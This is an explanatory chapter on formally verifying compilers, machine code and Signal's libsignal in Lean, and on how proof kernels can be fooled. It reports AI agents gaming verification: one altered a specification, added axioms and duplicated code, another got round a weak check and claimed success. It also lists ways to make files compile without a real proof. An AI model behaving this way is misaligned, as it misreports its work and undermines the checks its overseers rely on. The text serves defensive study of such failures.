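A proof about C code extends to the compiled program if the compiler has its own correctness proof, as CompCert does. The two proofs can be combined only if they use the same definition of what a C program means. The Verified Software Toolchain, which Pollard's group tried at Sandia, uses CompCert's definition for this reason.

*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes agents using the toolchain to prove memory safety for parts of the library that the attacker had targeted. The existing C code was hard to reason about because the decoder can stop partway through and resume later with its pointers intact. Any change to the contracts or to the model of the decoder required review. Compiling these parts with CompCert extends the guarantee to the assembly code, but Linux distributions normally use other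 compilers, and CompCert's theorem doesn't apply to their builds.

CompCert's proof is in Rocq, so a Lean project can't use it directly. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel coding agents ported the compiler and its proof to Lean in six weeks. The original took about three person-years, but the agents had a finished proof to follow, so the comparison does not show how long a new verified compiler would take.

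After a port, someone also has to compare the ported definitions of C and assembly language with the originals. If an agent mistranslated the meaning of one C operator and made the same mistake in the compiler, the two would match, and Lean would accept the proof. This comparison is much less work than reading the whole proof, but it is easy to skip when everything compiles.

Agents have also helped with new compiler proofs. The liblzma report cites Paraskevopoulou's use of Claude Code on CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. In 96 hours, Claude Code produced about 7,800 lines of proof for one transformation by adapting a technique that already worked for another.

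A verified compiler can still remove code that a program needs for security. To protect old messages, a program may overwrite a key with zeros after its last use. If the program never reads that memory again, a compiler may delete the overwrite as useless. CompCert's theorem would permit this, because it guarantees that compilation preserves the program's inputs and outputs, but not the contents of memory the program no longer uses.

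### Proving the binary

The remaining approach is to state the theorem about the machine code itself. The proof then covers whatever the compiler produced, so nobody has to trust the compiler. What the proof needs instead is a definition of the processor. Here is one for a toy processor with a single register and three instructions:

```lean
structure Cpu where
  reg : BitVec 32
  mem : BitVec 32 → BitVec 8

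inductive Instr
  | load  (addr : BitVec 32)
  | sub   (n : BitVec 32)
  | store (addr : BitVec 32)

def exec (c : Cpu) : Instr → Cpu
  | .load a  => { c with reg := (c.mem a).setWidth 32 }
  | .sub n   => { c with reg := c.reg - n }
  | .store a => { c with mem := fun b =>
                    if b = a then c.reg.setWidth 8 else c.mem b }
```

`BitVec 32` is a 32-bit number, and `mem` gives the byte stored at each address. `load` copies a byte into the register, `sub` subtracts a number from the register, and `store` writes the register's lowest eight bits back to memory. A compiler could turn the C statement `timer = timer - 1` into these three instructions in order, and an engineer would like to prove that they match the subtraction in the original Lean controller:

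```lean
theorem counts_down (c : Cpu) (a : BitVec 32) :
    ((List.foldl exec c [.load a, .sub 1, .store a]).mem a).toNat
      = (c.mem a).toNat - 1
```

`foldl` runs the instructions in order, and `toNat` converts a byte to a natural number. The theorem is false because, when the timer holds 0, the register wraps round to its largest value and the store writes 255, while the theorem's right-hand side is 0. A prover would get stuck on this case, which would power the press at start-up. If the compiled code skips the subtraction when the timer is zero, the corresponding theorem is true.

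A usable processor model has hundreds of instructions. People often write these models in Sail, a language made for describing processors, and use tools to generate definitions for proof assistants from them. *SafeJIT* (2026) illustrates how much work a proof down to the machine code can take. It describes a just-in-time compiler, a program that generates machine code while it runs, with Lean proofs for two kinds of processor. The compiler has about 6,500 lines of C. The proof for RISC-V takes 221,000 lines of Lean, or about 34 per line of C, and the one for x86-64 takes 264,000, or about 41.

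SymCrypt's proofs about Rust source took about seven and a half lines per line of code. The comparison with SafeJIT is rough, because SafeJIT's figures include definitions and generated files, and a program that writes machine code is unusually hard to verify. Still, it suggests that proofs about compiled code take several times as much text as proofs about source. A new compiler version or a different optimization setting can also change most of the instructions, and then someone has to repair the proof even though the source is the same.

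### AlphaProof Code and Signal

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had proved a large binary this way with a system called AlphaProof Code. The binary was the core of libsignal, Signal's implementation of the protocol that WhatsApp and Google Messages also use to encrypt messages. DeepMind compiled it, with some scaffolding, for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors (AArch64).

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe how people and agents shared the work:

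1. People set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with separate roles, such as writing specifications, proving, and coordinating the others.
2. Agents wrote Lean definitions of the AArch64 instructions, registers, memory and system calls, and of how a Linux process behaves.
3. People worked with several models to turn Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification.
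4. Agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, wrote the proofs.
5. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

The proofs total about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Some 1.2 million cover the protocol's mathematics, and 5.3 million show that the machine code meets the specification. Tom's Hardware calls this a "complete formal proof", which overstates the proofs' scope.

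LibNanews' *Signal* reports that people have to trust some 26,000 lines containing the specification and the description of the machine. This is about one line in 250, and it is the number that matters most for a reviewer, since Lean checks the rest. At 200 lines an hour, which is my assumption, a careful reviewer would need 130 hours to read them.

The machine description deserves particular attention because agents wrote it. If they misdescribed an instruction, Lean would still accept the proof, but the theorem might not hold for the real processor.

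DeepMind says that the project took four weeks and that comparable work has taken expert teams years. The earlier proofs of parts of Signal's code gave the researchers a head start. They report that most of their own effort went into specifications, and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* relays a warning from Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, against letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to candidates setting their own exam.

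### What the theorems guarantee

The proved properties concern confidentiality, authentication and recovery after an attacker has stolen some keys. They cover the two main parts of the protocol. PQXDH sets up a shared secret between two people, even if one of them is offline, and the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys afterwards. In simplified form, each step of a ratchet computes

(kₙ₊₁, mₙ) = H(kₙ)

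where H is a function that nobody knows how to run backwards, mₙ encrypts message *n*, and the phone deletes both kₙ and mₙ after use. Someone who copies the phone's memory at step *n* gets kₙ and can compute later keys, but can't recover the keys to earlier messages.

To protect later messages too, the two phones regularly mix in a fresh secret *s*, so that kₙ₊₁ depends on both kₙ and *s*. An attacker who copied kₙ and then lost access to the phone doesn't know *s*, so the new messages are safe again. If the attacker still has access, they learn *s* as well, and no ratchet can prevent that.

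The Triple Ratchet combines ordinary elliptic-curve secrets with ones designed to resist quantum computers. PQXDH also protects confidentiality against a future quantum computer, but its authentication still depends on elliptic curves. A proof of PQXDH therefore can't show that the whole exchange resists quantum attack.

### Putting two old bugs back

DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the code it examined. That is expected of well-studied software, but specifications too weak to expose a vulnerability would give the same result. To test the specifications, the researchers restored two real bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, in an isolated copy of the code. For each bug, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered code was insecure.

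Some news reports say only that the old versions could not pass verification. That would be much weaker evidence than a proof that the property is false, because an agent can fail to prove a true theorem when it runs out of time or ideas. For the press with the wrapping timer, such a proof would show that there is a history in which the output is on although nobody turned a key.

The test shows that the specifications exclude at least two mistakes that competent programmers made. However, the researchers chose bugs they already knew about, so the test can't show how many unknown kinds of mistake the specifications would miss.

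### What the result leaves out

Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* reports that the researchers assumed some low-level cryptographic functions were secure without verifying their code. This means assuming both that the code for a hash function or an elliptic-curve operation computes what its standard prescribes and that the mathematics behind it is hard to break. Nobody has proved the second assumption for any practical system of this kind.

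Verification could remove the assumption about the code. Sun and colleagues' proof for curve25519-dalek, which Signal uses, covers such operations, but it is written in Verus and concerns Rust source, so it can't directly complete a Lean theorem about AArch64 instructions. s2n-bignum, a library of large-number arithmetic with machine-checked proofs, is a closer match. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists an effort to port those proofs to Lean, including the part for AArch64. Signal would have to use s2n-bignum's code, or agents would have to verify the code Signal uses now.

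The theorems also cover only two-person conversations, not group chats, and they leave out the rest of the app. Malicious code elsewhere in the app could copy a message before it is encrypted, as Tom's Hardware points out, and every theorem about libsignal would still be true. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) approaches the apps separately, by verifying and monitoring models of Signal and WhatsApp.

The proof also doesn't cover the code on a user's phone. The theorem is about a particular AArch64 Linux build, although DeepMind's researchers describe the result as reaching "the exact code running on devices". An iPhone runs a different operating system and a different binary. To extend the guarantee to a user's phone, someone would have to prove the theorem for the build that the phone runs and confirm that the app store delivered that build unchanged.

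Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports, citing Wired, that Google did the analysis free of charge as research and declined to disclose the cost. The four weeks therefore measure only calendar time. The computing bill could have been modest, or higher than most other organizations would pay.

### From a messaging library to an embedded controller

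Kohli and Chaudhuri suggest medical device firmware and power grid software as later targets. A controller of this kind, like the one in the press, is in some ways easier to verify than libsignal. It often runs on a small processor without an operating system, so the proof needs no model of Linux, and the start-up code can be part of the verified program. Engineers can also read the bytes back from the device's memory and compare them with the bytes covered by the proof. The method would carry over to these controllers, but the AArch64 definitions would not carry over directly, because small controllers mostly use other instruction sets.

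*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote security software for machines without an operating system and proved it in SPARK. The proofs cover the source code, so the compiler still has to be trusted. In one case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Some defects also survived the proofs, including an encoder that worked for only one of its parameter settings. Proving the binary would not have caught that defect, because the fault was in what the specification required.

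Interrupts are harder to deal with. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor stop what it is doing, run a short routine, and return. Suppose the press controller stores its latched fault and an indicator lamp as two bits of the same byte, and the main program switches on the lamp:

| Event | Fault bit in memory |
|---|---|
| The main program loads the byte into a register | 0 |
| A sensor interrupt arrives, and its routine records a fault | 1 |
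| The main program sets the lamp bit and stores its copy | 0 |

The controller has lost the fault, and the press can run. Every instruction did what the processor model prescribes, but a model like the toy one above has no interrupts, so a proof based on it would miss the error. Either the proof has to allow for an interrupt between any two instructions, which multiplies the cases, or the program has to switch interrupts off around such changes. The designers could also avoid interrupts and have one loop read every sensor at fixed times, which makes the proof much simpler, but a signal may then wait until the next reading.

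The proof also needs to cover timing. The ten steps in the interlock's theorem mean ten seconds only if each step takes one second. The toy processor has no clock, so engineers would have to add the time each instruction takes and prove that the longest path through the loop finishes before the next step is due. On a simple processor with fixed instruction times, this is mostly addition. If the longest path takes 4,000 clock cycles at 16 MHz, the loop finishes in a quarter of a millisecond. Phone processors are much harder to analyse because an instruction's duration depends on what the processor did before.

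In the toy processor, loading from an address always returns the last byte stored there. Custom peripherals, such as the circuit that reads the keys or switches the motor, don't behave this way. Reading a sensor's address returns whatever the sensor measures, writing to a motor's address may start the motor, and reading a warning from some devices clears it. The proof needs a model of each device, and no public model exists for a circuit that one organization designed for its own use. Its engineers would have to write one from the circuit's documentation and test it against the hardware. The model would also have to include any hardware faults that the documentation doesn't mention.

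## What the proof checker guarantees

Lean's kernel checks the 5.3 million lines that connect Signal's machine code to its specification, so nobody has to read them. Klaus and colleagues relied on the same idea in May 2026 when they wrote that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" in their pipeline. Two months later, the kernel accepted an AI-assisted Lean file containing an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture. What people can conclude from the kernel's result depends on what it checks and on whether the writer of the proof is looking for gaps in those checks.

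### How a kernel checks a proof

In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type, and a proof is a term (an expression in the system's language) that has this type. Most programming languages give `3` the type "whole number". Lean does that too, and in the same way it gives a proof of `p ∧ q` the type `p ∧ q`. To check a proof, the kernel computes the term's type and compares it with the theorem. Here is a very small one:

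```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

`p` and `q` stand for any two statements, say "timer A is running" and "timer B is running". The proof is a function that turns a proof `h` of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p". The kernel works from the inside outwards:

1. `h` has type `p ∧ q`, so `h.right` has type `q` and `h.left` has type `p`.
2. `And.intro` joins two proofs into a proof of the combined statement, so the body of the function has type `q ∧ p`.
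3. The whole function therefore has type `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`, which is the theorem.

If the author had joined the two parts in their original order, the function's type would have been `p ∧ q → p ∧ q`, and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

The comparison at the end involves computation as well as matching text. To check that `start.timerA` equals 0, the kernel unfolds the definition of `start` and computes the result. The kernel also generates an induction rule for each data type that a file declares. The interlock proofs use the rule for lists. Several of the bugs described below arose in this computation or in generating induction rules.

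A kernel can be small because it never searches for a proof. `simp` and `omega` contain a lot of code, but a bug in them does no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad terms they produce. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a checker, describes the kernel as an implementation of Lean's logic with minimal machinery.

Isabelle's kernel follows a different design, which *50 years of proof assistants* traces to the Edinburgh LCF system. The programming language treats "theorem" as a protected data type, and only the kernel's inference rules can create values of that type. A tactic can run any code, but it can't create a theorem without those rules. The system saves memory because it doesn't have to keep whole proofs, but a second program can't check a proof unless the system also records the steps.

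### What acceptance means

A kernel is sound if it accepts only theorems that follow from the axioms. Lean's standard library has three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when one groups elements by some relation, related elements count as equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any type that has at least one.

Mathematicians use Lean's three standard axioms without worry. An extra axiom is dangerous because it may introduce a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. If a file contains one false axiom, or one accepted proof of a false statement, Lean will accept a proof that the press needs both keys and also a proof that it doesn't.

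The kernel also cannot check whether a theorem is the one the developers wanted. A theorem may be correctly proved and still be the wrong one, which is a specification problem. A file can also appear to prove the right theorem without doing so.

### Files that compile without proving the theorem

A Lean file compiles if Lean processes it without an error. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, point out that the features that make Lean flexible, such as new notation, custom tactics and new axioms, also create many ways to compile without proving the intended statement. The main ones look like this for the interlock:

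| Method | In the interlock | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | The proof is the single word `sorry`, and Lean only gives a warning | The theorem's axiom list includes `sorryAx` |
| Added axiom | The file declares, without proof, that a running timer implies a recent key turn | The axiom list includes a name outside the standard three |
| Altered statement | `take 10` has gone, or `run` has a new definition | A comparison with a separate copy that the writer can't edit |
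| Compiled evaluation | Lean compiles a calculation, runs it and takes the result as proved | The axiom list includes an extra axiom for the calculation |
| Skipping the kernel | A program in the file adds the theorem to Lean's records as if the kernel had checked it | A new kernel run over every declaration |

The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. Placeholders can legitimately stand in for proofs that haven't been written yet, as when the SymCrypt agents stated all their theorems before proving any. They are a problem only if any remain at the end.

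A check for altered statements has to compare every definition the theorem uses as well as the theorem's text. If an agent changed `run` so that it always returned the starting state, the text of `output_needs_both_keys` would not change, but the theorem would be trivially true because the output would never come on.

Compiled evaluation adds Lean's compiler and its built-in functions to the trusted base. Each of these functions has a logical definition, which proofs use, and a fast compiled version, which runs. If the two disagree, Lean can prove both answers and therefore anything. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean's editor marked as correct. The fault was in a function that extracts substrings, and the security firm's engineers found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The kernel was not at fault, and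 the proof's axiom list shows that it relies on compiled evaluation, but someone who looked only at the editor's check marks would have missed the problem.

### Tools for checking proofs from an untrusted writer

Lean users have several tools that look for these problems, and each rests on different assumptions:

| Tool | What it does | What it assumes | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE's `verify_proof` | Rejects placeholders, extra axioms, altered statements and declarations marked unsafe | Every declaration in Lean's records has already passed the kernel | 0.97 s |
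| lean4checker | Runs every declaration through the kernel again | The theorem is the right one, and the kernel is sound | not tested |
| SafeVerify | Compares the submission with a target file and checks the declarations again | The kernel is sound | 10.1 s |
| Comparator | Compares statements, exports the proof from a sandbox and checks the exported copy | The kernel that checks the copy is sound | 95.7 s |

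The times come from Xin and colleagues, who built AXLE at the company Axiom Math and ran three of the tools on 1,000 requests from AXLE's users. They left out lean4checker, which now comes with Lean, because it does not compare a proof with an outside statement.

AXLE and Comparator gave the same verdict on all 938 requests that Comparator finished within ten minutes. AXLE and SafeVerify disagreed on seven requests, all because SafeVerify treated automatically generated names as missing theorems. Xin and colleagues found no ordinary request that AXLE wrongly accepted, though they say people can deliberately construct one.

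The 100% agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Both tools rejected the proof in 880 of the 938 cases, so only the other 58 test whether AXLE accepts proofs it should reject. By the 3/*n* rule, the error rate could still be as high as about 5% even with no errors in 58 proofs. The requests also came from customers who had no reason to attack the checker.

AXLE is a sensible choice inside a training run or an agent's loop, where a program checks thousands of attempts and a person will more strictly examine the ones that pass. The developers of a weapon controller accept a final proof only once per release, so even a full day of checking would be a small delay. They have good reason to use the strictest tool available, preferably with more than one kernel.

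### Bugs in the kernel

Comparator can't help if the kernel it relies on has a bug. Most proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Rocq (formerly Coq) has averaged roughly one critical bug a year, and its team has published a list going back to version 8.0. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson writes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that another could turn up at any time.

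In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found five in Lean within two months:

| Fix released | How people found it | Fault | What still caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel let stray variables into some definitions | Comparator |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel left some arguments of data types unchecked | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
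| 14 September | Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, with internal models | The equality test gave answers that depended on earlier questions | nanoda |
| 14 September | Selsam, with internal models | The kernel let a proof carry data that a term could read | Probably Lean4Lean |
| 14 September | Selsam, with internal models | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Kernels that don't use that runtime |

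nanoda is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes another, written in Lean itself so that its developers can prove it correct. They have done this for parts of it, and the work exposed an earlier soundness bug.

The bug of 28 July attracted the most attention. The Collatz conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always eventually reach 1. Extensive testing supports it, but nobody has proved it. On 25 July, Kumar published a Lean "disproof" without placeholders, and the kernel accepted it.

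*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes a bug involving data types with a parameter that none of their contents mention. When the kernel generated the induction rule for such a type nested inside another, it dropped the unused parameter before checking it. An invalid expression in that position was enough to derive a contradiction. Ordinary Lean source code can't reach the bug because Lean checks the expression earlier, so a file exploiting it had to contain a program that sent the declaration straight to the kernel.

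On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), released the same day, warns that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator. The bug Hulin had found was milder. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

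Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the three September bugs. The one about data in proofs shows how a small oversight can make the logic inconsistent. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If one proof could carry the number 0 and another the number 1, and a term could read the number back out, then 0 would equal 1. The kernel must therefore reject terms that take data out of proofs. But when it couldn't determine whether something was a proof, it treated it as ordinary data instead of rejecting the term.

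The runtime bug resembles the press timer that wraps from 0 to 255. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object with a 32-bit counter and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to wrap the counter, make the kernel reuse memory that was still in use, and obtain a proof of `False`, even though the kernel's logic was correct.

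Rocq also had flaws reported that summer. It arranges types in levels called universes, because a type that contained itself would allow a contradiction like the one from the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Users can switch off the check on these levels for part of a file. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), versions up to 9.2.0 did not fully restore the check at the end of that part. The flaw is listed in a public database of security vulnerabilities, which makes sense if a proof's author might exploit it.

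VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* describes a flaw in Rocq's equivalent of the axiom list. A user can turn off the universe check, prove a false statement in a module, and pass the result on in a way that loses the record that the check was off. The audit then reports no suspicious assumptions. The separate checker coqchk rejects the compiled file. Rocq's developers list the problem as unfixed and rate its risk as moderate for people who don't run coqchk.

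An hour is a very quick fix, but it doesn't include the time before anyone noticed the bug. Developers who rely on a proof should keep it and recheck it with later kernels, since a proof that passed in June might have depended on a bug discovered in July.

All the September bugs required a deliberately constructed input. Lean FRO concludes that they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for developers who only compile their own code. This is reassuring about proofs that people wrote in good faith, such as CompCert's, because its designers had no reason to plant a term that triggers a rare bug in Rocq and were very unlikely to do so by accident. But the case for AI-written proofs assumes that nobody has to trust the model, so all of those proofs count as untrusted.

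### How much a second kernel helps

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues for using several kernels because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is true of most bugs, but the argument is weakened by Knight and Leveson's experiment, which showed that separately written programs often share mistakes. Separately written kernels can share them too.

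Copied code can carry bugs from one kernel to another. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of data types is a port of the official kernel's. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests kernels on valid and invalid proofs, includes *sonanoda*, a fork of nanoda. According to the site, sonanoda rejects all 49 invalid test proofs. That is a good sign, but the tests cover only mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

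nanoda also allowed data to be extracted from proofs, although it is a separate implementation in another language. Both kernels failed to handle the case where a term's type could not be determined.

Different kernels can have the same bug if they depend on the same software. A kernel written in Lean runs on Lean's runtime, so it would share the counter bug. Lean 4.34.0 requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because errors in older versions could in rare cases lead Lean to unsound results. Any other kernel that used an old copy of GMP might have the same problem.

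In a discussion among developers (Breitner and Henson, 2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote that he expected more corner cases where it is unclear whether the official kernel's behaviour is a rule or an accident of its code. If someone writing a second kernel settles such a case by copying the first, the second kernel is not an independent check on that case, where one would help.

A second checker doesn't fully protect against a determined proof writer, even if its bugs are unrelated to the first's. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted Kumar's disproof. That version checked the bad expression that the official kernel skipped, but the expression was in a form that nanoda accepted because of a different bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported a week earlier.

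If each kernel independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly accepting a random faulty proof, both would accept it one time in a million. That figure doesn't apply to a writer who searches for a faulty proof that passes both, because the search isn't random. The writer needs a bug in each kernel and a way to combine them, which is harder than finding one bug but not a thousand times harder. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

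An independent kernel is still worth running. It would have stopped most of the bugs in the table if users had installed its current version. Lean FRO plans to make such checks routine by February 2027. One command will export a development and recheck it, another option will run every kernel shipped with Lean, and the distribution will include Comparator and newly written independent kernels. Lean 4.34.0 also makes the official kernel check the induction rules it generates, so some future mistakes in the code that generates them should cause a rejection.

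### A writer that is rewarded for acceptance

Coding agents already use the simpler methods in the table of misleading files. Arnaud Spiwack, a Rocq specialist, asked an agent to write a small program for solving logic puzzles, together with its proofs. He reports in *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026) that the agent altered his specification, assumed lemmas as axioms, and once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving a rewritten version correct. Because of such behaviour, SymCrypt's agents need a person's approval before they change a specification or an axiom.

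Spiwack advises keeping the few statements that matter in a separate place, with trivial proofs, so that any change to them stands out. He found that a reader overlooks a small change to a lemma in a file of several thousand lines.

If the checker used in reinforcement learning accepts placeholders or restated theorems, training will reward those tricks until the model uses them regularly, as Xin and colleagues warn. A kernel bug would have the same effect, but a model is much less likely to find one.

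The risk is concentrated in theorems that are false. When a program is correct, the model can usually find an honest proof. When the program has a bug that violates the specification, no honest proof exists, and a model that keeps trying can succeed only by finding a hole in the checker. Suppose, purely for illustration, that developers ask for proofs of a million programs:

- 900,000 are correct, and the model proves 60% of them, which makes 540,000 accepted proofs.
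- 100,000 are faulty, and the model gets round the checker for one in a thousand of them, which makes 100.

About one accepted program in 5,400 is then faulty. That might be a great improvement for ordinary software, but it is far above one in a billion. The rate also may not stay constant, because a trick that worked once can work again on every other faulty program until somebody notices it.

Developers can test for this by mixing false theorems into the model's tasks. For example, the C version of the interlock violates `output_needs_both_keys` because its timers wrap to 255. If a checker accepts a proof that it satisfies the theorem, the developers have found a hole. A model that reports a counterexample or gives up has behaved correctly. Spiwack found that his agent was good at producing counterexamples when it concluded that something was unprovable.

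### A proof of 17 million lines

Some proofs are too long for people to check by reading them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, with the help of Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. The next day, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, declared "full confidence" in the proof.

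They didn't have to read 17 million lines to check what the proof claims to prove. Mathlib, the library, already contained this definition:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

Every complex number *s* where the zeta function is zero, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part one half. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes the point where the function is undefined and Lean assigns it an arbitrary value. A mathematician can compare this statement with a textbook in a few minutes, but also needs to read the definition of `riemannZeta`. For Signal, the corresponding text is 26,000 lines long and has no textbook version to compare it with.

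People then checked for each way a file can be misleading. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of participants independently compiled the library and obtained the same proof file. They ran the checkers on that exported file, so hostile code in the source could not interfere with the checkers. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 modules and checked the axioms, and that the nanoda checker accepted 1,484,729 declarations.

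*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian report, adds that two comparison tools matched the five main theorems to their intended statements and that Lean4Lean accepted every module. On 22 November, the official kernel was still checking the complete exported file, which is large enough to make checking a substantial computing task.

All the kernels could still share a bug that these checks would miss. In mathematics, experts' expectations provide some independent evidence. Most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis for other reasons, and the kernels' result agrees with them. The Collatz disproof contradicted expectations, so people looked for a bug and found it within three days. An accepted proof that a controller is correct would get no such scrutiny, because everyone involved hopes it is true. Testing the compiled program is one way to get independent evidence, because a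 test result that contradicts the theorem would immediately expose a false proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still lists the problem as open. James Maynard, a mathematician quoted by TecnoAndroid, points out that establishing that a theorem is true doesn't explain why. Engineers need that explanation less than mathematicians do, at least until the program changes and someone who doesn't understand the proof has to repair it.

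### Tools that rely on solvers

Dafny, Verus, SPARK and Frama-C have no kernel in this sense. When Dafny verified `KeyTurned`, its solver searched for values that would break an invariant and reported that none exist. Normally no separate program checks that answer.

The trusted base therefore includes the solver, the translation code and the built-in axioms about things like sequences and whole numbers. A mistake in any of them can make a faulty program pass. Lean FRO, whose language competes with Dafny for users, describes Dafny's trusted base as "vast" in slides from June 2026. De Moura wrote Z3, the best-known of these solvers, before he started Lean. Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, which shows that tools of this kind can be very useful even though a "verified" result from them is weaker evidence.

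The simpler ways to cheat exist here too. Dafny has an `assume` statement, which makes the solver accept a condition without proof, much like `sorry`. Verus allows axioms, like those that CryptoProver's agent invented. A script can search for both and compare the contracts with a protected copy, but it usually can't check the proof with a second kernel, because these tools don't usually produce a proof that a kernel could check.

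Engineers can keep the solver's speed and trust it less if a proof checker's kernel checks the result, as Isabelle's kernel does with the proofs Sledgehammer finds. In Lean, the automatic tactic `grind` uses techniques from modern solvers and produces ordinary proof terms for the kernel. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean, used to run about three times slower than Dafny. After its developers moved it to a new framework, it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks, according to Lean FRO's preliminary results.

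Sandia's use of Frama-C for C code falls between these approaches. Frama-C can send the same formula to several solvers, or to Rocq for a proof that a kernel checks, so the result doesn't have to depend on a single solver. But Frama-C first translates the C code and its contracts into formulas, and a mistake in that translation would get past both the solvers and Rocq.

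## What the specification must capture

A kernel compares a proof with a theorem, but no program compares the theorem with what people wanted. The press interlock's first two theorems, for example, hold even for a controller that never turns the output on. The missing requirement is easy to write:

```lean
theorem keys_turn_output_on (now : Input) (past : List Input) :
    now.keyA = true → now.keyB = true →
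      (now :: past).any (·.fault) = false →
        output (run (now :: past)) = true
```

If both operators turn their keys at this step and no fault has ever arrived, the press must have power. The controller that is always off violates this theorem, but another useless one satisfies it:

```lean
def output (s : State) : Bool :=
  s.timerA == 10 && s.timerB == 10 && !s.fault
```

A timer reads 10 only at the step when someone turns its key. The operators would have to turn both keys in the same step, and the press would have power for that step alone. All three theorems are still true. A developer could go on adding theorems as such cases come to mind, but for this controller it is possible to pin down the output completely:

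```lean
theorem output_exact (h : List Input) :
    output (run h) =
      ((h.take 10).any (·.keyA) && (h.take 10).any (·.keyB)
        && !h.any (·.fault))
```

This gives one right answer for every history, and the other three theorems follow from it. Few programs have such a short complete specification. Spiwack's puzzle solver had a simple specification, but the main invariant needed to prove it ran to about 50 lines, and he forgot parts of it at first. He found that the program's code for reading the input file and the command line didn't really have a specification.

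### Empty assumptions and missing seconds

Most theorems about programs carry assumptions. Microsoft describes its SymCrypt proofs as covering "all inputs that satisfy the stated preconditions". If no input satisfies them, the theorem covers nothing. The interlock's timers never exceed 10, and a developer who wants to give the prover this fact might type the inequality backwards:

```lean
theorem keys_needed (h : List Input) (range : (run h).timerA > 10) :
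    output (run h) = true → (h.take 10).any (·.keyA) = true
```

No history puts a timer above 10, so the assumption is never satisfied and the theorem is true whatever its conclusion is. Lean would accept a proof of it even if `output` always returned `true`. Someone skimming the file could miss this, because the conclusion is right and the assumption looks like a harmless range check.

The interlock has a different fault that no proof about `run` can reveal. Suppose the written requirement said ten seconds, not ten steps. At a quarter of a millisecond per pass, the window is 2.5 milliseconds, and hardly any pair of operators will be able to start the press. If each pass takes six seconds, the window is a minute, long enough for one person to turn the first key, walk to the second, and turn it, which defeats the purpose of having two keys. `output_exact` is true in both cases. To fix this,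 the developers could attach a clock reading to every input and write the theorem about those readings, but they would have to assume that the clock is right.

### Kinds of specification error

| Error | In the interlock | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | The timer must exceed 10, which never happens | A proof that some history meets the assumption |
| Incomplete | Nothing requires the press ever to run | Deliberate changes to the code |
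| Mistranslated | "And" became "or", so one key is enough | Test cases, or a second draft by someone else |
| Wrong about the environment | The keys are so close together that one person can turn both | Review by people who know the site |
| Silent on timing | Ten steps, with no length for a step | Measurement, or a clock in the model |
| Silent on leakage | The response time gives away a secret | Analysis of the compiled program |
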